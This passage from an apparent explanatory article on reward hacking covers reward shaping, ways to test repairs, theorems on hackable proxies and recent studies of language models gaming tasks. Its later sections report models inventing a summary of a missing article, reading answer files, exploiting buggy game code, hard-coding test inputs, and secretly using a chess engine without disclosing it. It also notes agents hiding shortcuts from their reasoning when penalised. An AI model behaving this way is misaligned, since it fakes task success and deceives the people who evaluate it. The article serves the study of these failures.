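| Early episodes ending in lava, wide view | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| Early episodes ending in lava, narrow view | 19% | 58% | 43% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led through the gap. The straight-line potential often pointed into the lava and made no clear difference to learning overall.

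Both potentials increased deaths early in training. A potential equal to minus the distance rises to zero when an episode ends, even if it ends in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, an agent that dies collects the same shaping total as one that reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate bonus. The extra deaths hardly matter in a simulated game, but they would matter a great deal for a robot training in the real world.

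Guidance can also stop an agent from learning at all. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, even though the best policy stays the same. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's easier task, which had a wall instead of lava, every agent with a narrow view learned when given no guidance. With the shortest-path potential, 3 of 10 got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small bonus that this potential gives for standing still. They reversed it, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the researchers don't know why.

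**Demonstrations** are often the easiest remedy, since a designer who has run the scripted-alternative test already has a script for the agent to copy. They helped the Pommerman agents described earlier, and apparently Osei's cleaning agent. Osei's recordings were overwritten, which suggests keeping demonstrations in separate storage and drawing on them throughout training. However, the agent may also learn the demonstrator's mistakes. If the old habit earns more reward, the agent has an incentive to return to it once the demonstrations stop.

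**Novelty bonuses** need no demonstrator, but they can create a new habit, as happened when the Pokémon agent took to watching animated flowers. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several ways to convert a novelty bonus so that it leaves the best policy unchanged, under certain assumptions. A converted bonus shouldn't make flower-watching the best policy, though an agent could still waste a lot of training time on it.

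**Training several good strategies** lets the designer choose among them afterwards. Brindise and colleagues tested their corridor method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid of ice with holes, and one move in ten slips to the side. When they required at least 99 percent of the best known return, the method found one corridor, and at 90 percent it found another.

They compared it with *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best policy found so far for each type of behaviour and looks for improvements by varying those policies. The figures are the share of 500 attempts in which the agent got to the end of the corridor safely:

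| | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each corridor | 48.6% | 72.6% |
| Quality-diversity search, version 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Quality-diversity search, version 2 | none found | 38.2% |

Slippery ice is difficult for quality-diversity search because the same policy takes a different path each time. A policy can slide through a corridor once by luck, and the search then records it as a good policy for that corridor. The comparison was brief and used basic versions of the search, so it is weak evidence about games without slipping. Corridor 2 stops well short of the goal, so its higher figures don't show that it is the safer way there.

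Training a policy for each corridor has two drawbacks. First, even this small grid has hundreds of possible corridors before the method rules any out. Second, the method needs good value estimates in advance, so it is better at finding variations on a good solution than at finding the first one. It rewards the agent at the end of a corridor with the estimated value of that place, and it skips corridors that end somewhere with a low estimate. If those estimates came from a collapsed agent, the method could skip the part of the map that the agent had never learned to use.

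### Penalising the behaviour, not the report of it

The easiest trigger for a penalty is often a report, such as a sensor reading, an alarm from a monitoring program or the agent's own explanation. An agent can then avoid the penalty by changing the report. The cleaning agent's rug, for example, made the sensor stop counting the cell as dirty while the dirt was still there.

If training penalises an agent for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the agent may learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

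In a game, the designer can usually attach the penalty to the event itself, because the game program can detect when a character dies or a rug is placed. If only the agent's written explanation reveals the bad behaviour, it is safer to use the explanation to find the cause and then repair the reward or the training conditions. Penalising the explanation could remove the designer's best evidence without changing the behaviour.

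## How to test a repair, and what no test can guarantee

If a repaired boat no longer circles the lagoon, that is good news but weak evidence, since the designer chose the repair with circling in mind. The habit may return in another training run, or a more skilful agent may find a different exploit in the new reward. A fuller test has five steps:

1. Choose a hidden performance measure, and decide before training what score would count as a failure.
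2. Retrain the agent from scratch with several random seeds, and look at the worst run as well as the average.
3. Keep training well past the point where the agent looks good enough, and plot the reward and the hidden measure together.
4. Repeat the training with a stronger learner, such as one with a larger network, finer controls or a clearer view of the game.
5. Search deliberately for new exploits.

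The hidden measure becomes a less reliable check each time the designer uses it to choose between repairs. Someone who tries ten repairs and keeps the one with the highest hidden score has probably kept one whose score was partly luck. The final check needs fresh training runs and, ideally, a second measure that was not used to choose the repair.

Two or three seeds are too few to test a repair. If the habit returns in one training run out of five, there is about a 33 percent chance that five runs will all look fine (0.8⁵). It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

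To search for exploits, the designer can train a separate, throwaway agent on

search reward = repaired reward − w × hidden measure

where w is a positive weight. This agent learns to earn reward while doing badly at the intended goal. If it succeeds, the designer can compare the return from its behaviour, under the repaired reward alone, with the return from the intended behaviour. An exploit that earns less is a smaller worry, though a change of level or time limit could reverse the ranking. If the search finds nothing, that is only mildly reassuring, because the throwaway agent can get stuck on one behaviour like any other.

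### Why the test needs a stronger learner

The case for the fourth step comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study of how exploits depend on the strength of the agent. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated city with COVID-19, a simulated patient with diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. They scored every agent on a true reward that it was not trained on.

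The experiments mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Testing only the smaller networks would have given a designer little warning of these drops.

One of the abrupt falls happened where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward depended on commuting time, and the proxy used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so that the other cars never had to slow down. Some invented numbers show why this pays. If the car merges, suppose that all 20 cars average 20 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, 19 cars drive at 25 and one stands still, so the average is

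19 × 25 / 20 = 23.75

The average speed rises by almost a fifth, and one car never arrives.

Riverraid shows why the designer should vary training time as well as network size. In one version, the true reward favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. This is one of the four proxies for which Pan and colleagues recorded no fall in true reward as networks grew. But when they trained an agent for longer, both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

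In another version, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks did well on both, since a plane that survives scores points for passing checkpoints. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. A designer who looked only at the overall trend could have missed these agents.

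Two checks that take less work gave little protection. The first looks at whether the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, they did, even for trained agents that were exploiting the proxy. The second compares a new agent's actions with those of a trusted agent and flags the new one if they differ too much. The researchers tested several such detectors on pairs of agents, one acceptable and one not. Each detector identified the unacceptable agent less than 60 percent of the time on at least one task, where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

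These experiments are several years old, and newer results complicate the idea that stronger agents exploit more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden pass rates, but none eliminated it.

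This is the opposite of the trend in the 2022 study, but the two studies measure different things. Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, even one left by an honest attempt whose parts don't fit together, and stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Some of the gaps came from plain exploits, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Giving the agents more rounds of revision did not reliably shrink the gap. A designer can't assume that a stronger learner will be better or worse, and has to run the test.

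### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Testing more agents gives more evidence, but a theorem limits what it can establish. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Writing J for expected return, this means that there are two policies A and B with

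J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A)

Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the robot's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
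| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

In the second row, the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. In the last row, the proxy gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, but the true rewards are 2.5 and 3. The proxy in the first row is safe because it leaves out only the kitchen, which is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

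That safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Take the first row again, and compare a robot that cleans only the kitchen with one that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 0 | 1 |
| Attic with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A more accurate proxy doesn't fix this. If it gave 0.9 for cleaning the kitchen, a robot that cleaned the attic with probability 0.95 would get a higher proxy return than one that cleaned the kitchen, but a lower true return.

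Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all randomised policies, only two kinds of proxy are free of the problem. One is a proxy under which every policy earns the same, which is useless for training. The other is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For agents that can randomise once, at the start of an episode, the argument is short:

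1. Suppose that a pair of rewards is not hackable, and that policies differ in return under each of them. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both.
2. Let an agent play the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, its return moves in a straight line from the lowest to the highest, under either reward.
3. Now take any other policy. One value of λ matches its true return, and one matches its proxy return. If these values differ, a λ between them gives a mixture that beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
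4. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

For the cleaning robot, the best policy cleans all three rooms and the worst cleans none. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ, and the worst otherwise, has the same true return as cleaning only the kitchen when λ = 1/3, and the same proxy return when λ = 0. Halfway between, at λ = 1/6, the mixture has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen (0.33 against 0) but a lower true return (0.5 against 1).

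The result also holds for agents that randomise afresh at every step, though the proof is harder. It still holds if the designer considers only policies that come close to the highest proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies. So the theorem applies even if the designer assumes that training will go well.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of policies, there is a safe proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The result fails if all these points lie on one line.

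The potential-based bonuses described earlier satisfy the theorem because they don't change the ranking of policies, but most other repairs don't satisfy it. A larger bonus for finishing a race may rank finishing above circling, as the designer wanted, but some other pair of policies will still be in the wrong order. A test compares only the agents that the designer has trained, so however many there are, it can't show that the reward ranks all possible policies correctly.

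### How much the theorem should worry a designer

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reward counts as hackable if any harmful improvement exists, whether or not training would find it. A pair of policies counts even if their true returns differ by a millionth of a point, or if no learner would ever move from one to the other. They give the example of a dishwashing robot that might do more good by solving climate change, but is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

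In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often optimising a proxy reward does harm. They generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards for gridworlds and other small environments, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Designers don't write rewards at random, so this isn't an estimate for real games, but it shows that the fall is common but not inevitable.

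They also explain the fall geometrically. Picture each policy as a point on a map, placed according to how often it takes each action in each situation. Suppose the true reward is the distance north, and the proxy is the distance north plus the distance east. Training moves the policy north-east, and each step of one unit north and one unit east adds 1 to the true reward and 2 to the proxy. But the rules of the game limit which policies are possible, so the map has walls. If the policy reaches a wall that runs two units east for every unit south, further optimising the proxy slides it along the wall, and each unit south raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

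This picture leads to a rule for stopping early. The designer picks the largest angle θ that could plausibly separate the directions of the two rewards, and stops training when the proxy's rate of increase drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. Here the steepest rate is 2/√2, or about 1.41 per unit of distance, which the proxy reaches in the open. Since θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. Along the wall the proxy rises by only 1/√5, or about 0.45, per unit of distance, so training stops at the wall.

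In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 percent, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the designer's θ is too small. A simpler method, for a designer with a hidden measure, is to save copies throughout training, keep the one that scores best on that measure, and then check it on fresh episodes.

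Two saved copies of the agent are not enough to show how the true reward is changing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as a system selects a model's answers more strictly by a proxy. The true reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an inaccurate proxy need not cause a decline, since one that overrates every answer by the same amount still picks the right ones.

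### Staying close to a policy that works

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a less demanding definition. It starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. The proxy is hackable if optimising it fully produces an agent that does worse than the base policy on the true reward. Under this definition, a proxy can rank many policies wrongly and still be acceptable.

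They also prove that an agent is safer if it stays close to the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new boat policy gains 0.9 on the proxy. If the base policy spent half its time in the lagoon and the new one spends all its time there but otherwise behaves the same way, D is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The true reward must then rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the base policy spent only a fifth of its time in the lagoon, D is 4 and the formula gives about −0.38, so the true reward could fall. If the base policy never entered the lagoon, there is no guarantee.

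The researchers tested this in five environments, including three from the 2022 study by Pan and colleagues. The simplest is a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also pays the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered. These are median true rewards over five training runs:

| Agent | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | 2.35 |
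| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for choosing different actions from the base policy | 6.24 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty based on D | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | 8.54 |

Penalising differences in action choice helped less because small changes in each action can add up and take the agent somewhere quite new. The penalty based on D even beat training on the true reward, probably because a decent base policy helped the agent learn.

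The table shows the best of several penalty strengths, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to know which was best. A designer would have to use the hidden measure to choose the strength, and would then need another measure for the final test. If the designer uses the collapsed agent as the base policy, the penalty will help to preserve the habit, so a script or a human demonstrator is a better choice.

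A repair that passes its tests may need testing again when the designer upgrades the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in an idealised setting, that an imperfect proxy can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent does great harm unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true reward.

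### Agents that can read the goal

The agent steering the boat had no way to learn that it was in a race. A language model can read a statement of the goal, and one of the models that Çağatan and Zhao tested completed laps after they told it to. Stating the goal is easy, but recent studies suggest that it is not a reliable repair.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, the model has to complete several written assignments, but the file describing one of them is empty. A script checks only whether every assignment has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of its attempts in most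 of the eight tasks.

The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, to see whether this training contributes to gaming. The trained versions gamed their tasks 32 to 170 percent more often, so a model that had gamed 10 percent of its attempts would game about 13 to 27 percent after training. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some models without this training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

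Telling a model not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except one that had rarely gamed anyway, but some gaming remained. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that a designer can forbid an exploit only after thinking of it. They also accept that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of the tasks at least one model seldom gamed, so the intended behaviour can't have been very hard to work out.

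Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games so that a program could detect when a model used them. The model gets a small file system along with the game. The file system may contain a file with the answer, or source code with a bug, such as a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that lets the player put a large disk on a small one. In two-player games, the model may find its opponent's instructions, or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads.

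Twelve models used exploits in an average of 17.2 percent of trials across four types of exploit. Each trial was a series of three games. Individual models averaged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate mostly rose as the games got harder, for example when the researchers allowed fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Forbidding exploits reduced their use but did not end it.

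In a longer series of Wordle games, in which the model remembered earlier ones, a model that had once read the answer file almost always did so again. The model's network did not change between games, so the repetition must have come from what it remembered, even though it looks like a collapse. The repetition is weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than Roth and colleagues think, because a model that honestly thought it could read any file would also repeat itself, and the standard instructions did not say otherwise. However, some models wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

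Before relying on the test procedure, a designer can also check it by putting a known fault back into the game, such as targets that reappear, and seeing whether the five steps expose it.

### A chess test with one phrase defined

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much can depend on wording. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, had already reported that when told to win against a chess engine, reasoning models such as o3 often hacked the game without any prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

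Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, ran a more recent version of the experiment with GPT-6 Astra. The instructions told the model that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", and that only a win would score. The computer also had the chess engine Stockfish installed. The model used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final message.

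Hoang suspected that the model might count available tools as part of its ability, and so linked the phrase to a short definition of one's own ability as working things out through one's own knowledge and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid anything. With it in place, the model used the engine in 0 of 5 games and lost them all.

Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and ran the five most promising another ten times each. Three short definitions based on reasoning each gave 0 uses in 10 games, and "Your own knowledge" gave 3. Simply replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" gave 1. These were fresh games, so the figures don't depend on lucky results in the first round.

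The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. At the 95 percent confidence level, 20 uses in 20 games imply a rate of at least 86 percent, and 0 in 5 imply a rate of at most 45 percent. The model could therefore still cheat sometimes under the clearer instructions. The experiment also covers only one model and one game.

The result does count against two simple explanations. One forum post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes reflexes instilled by training from a flexible pursuit of reward. A model with a reflex to use any available engine should have kept using it after the wording changed. So should a model that cared only about its score, since it had no other realistic way to win. The model instead followed the clearer instruction and scored nothing, although it may have assumed that a win with the engine would not count.

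Training may still have taught the model a subtler habit of settling any ambiguity in whichever way scores best. In Hoang's experiment, this habit would look exactly like an honest misunderstanding, because the looser reading of "your ability" was also the one that won games. To tell the two apart, a researcher could keep the ambiguous phrase but make using the engine lose points. A model that sincerely thinks its ability includes tools should say so under both scoring rules when asked what the phrase means. If its reading changes with the scoring, the habit is the better explanation.

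Even if the model was only mistaken, better wording is an incomplete repair. Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objects that Hoang could try every phrasing and see which one worked, whereas someone using a model for a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. For language-model agents, the designer should therefore vary the wording too. Once an instruction works, the designer can ask several people to write the same request in their own words, without seeing the successful version, and measure how often the old behaviour comes back.
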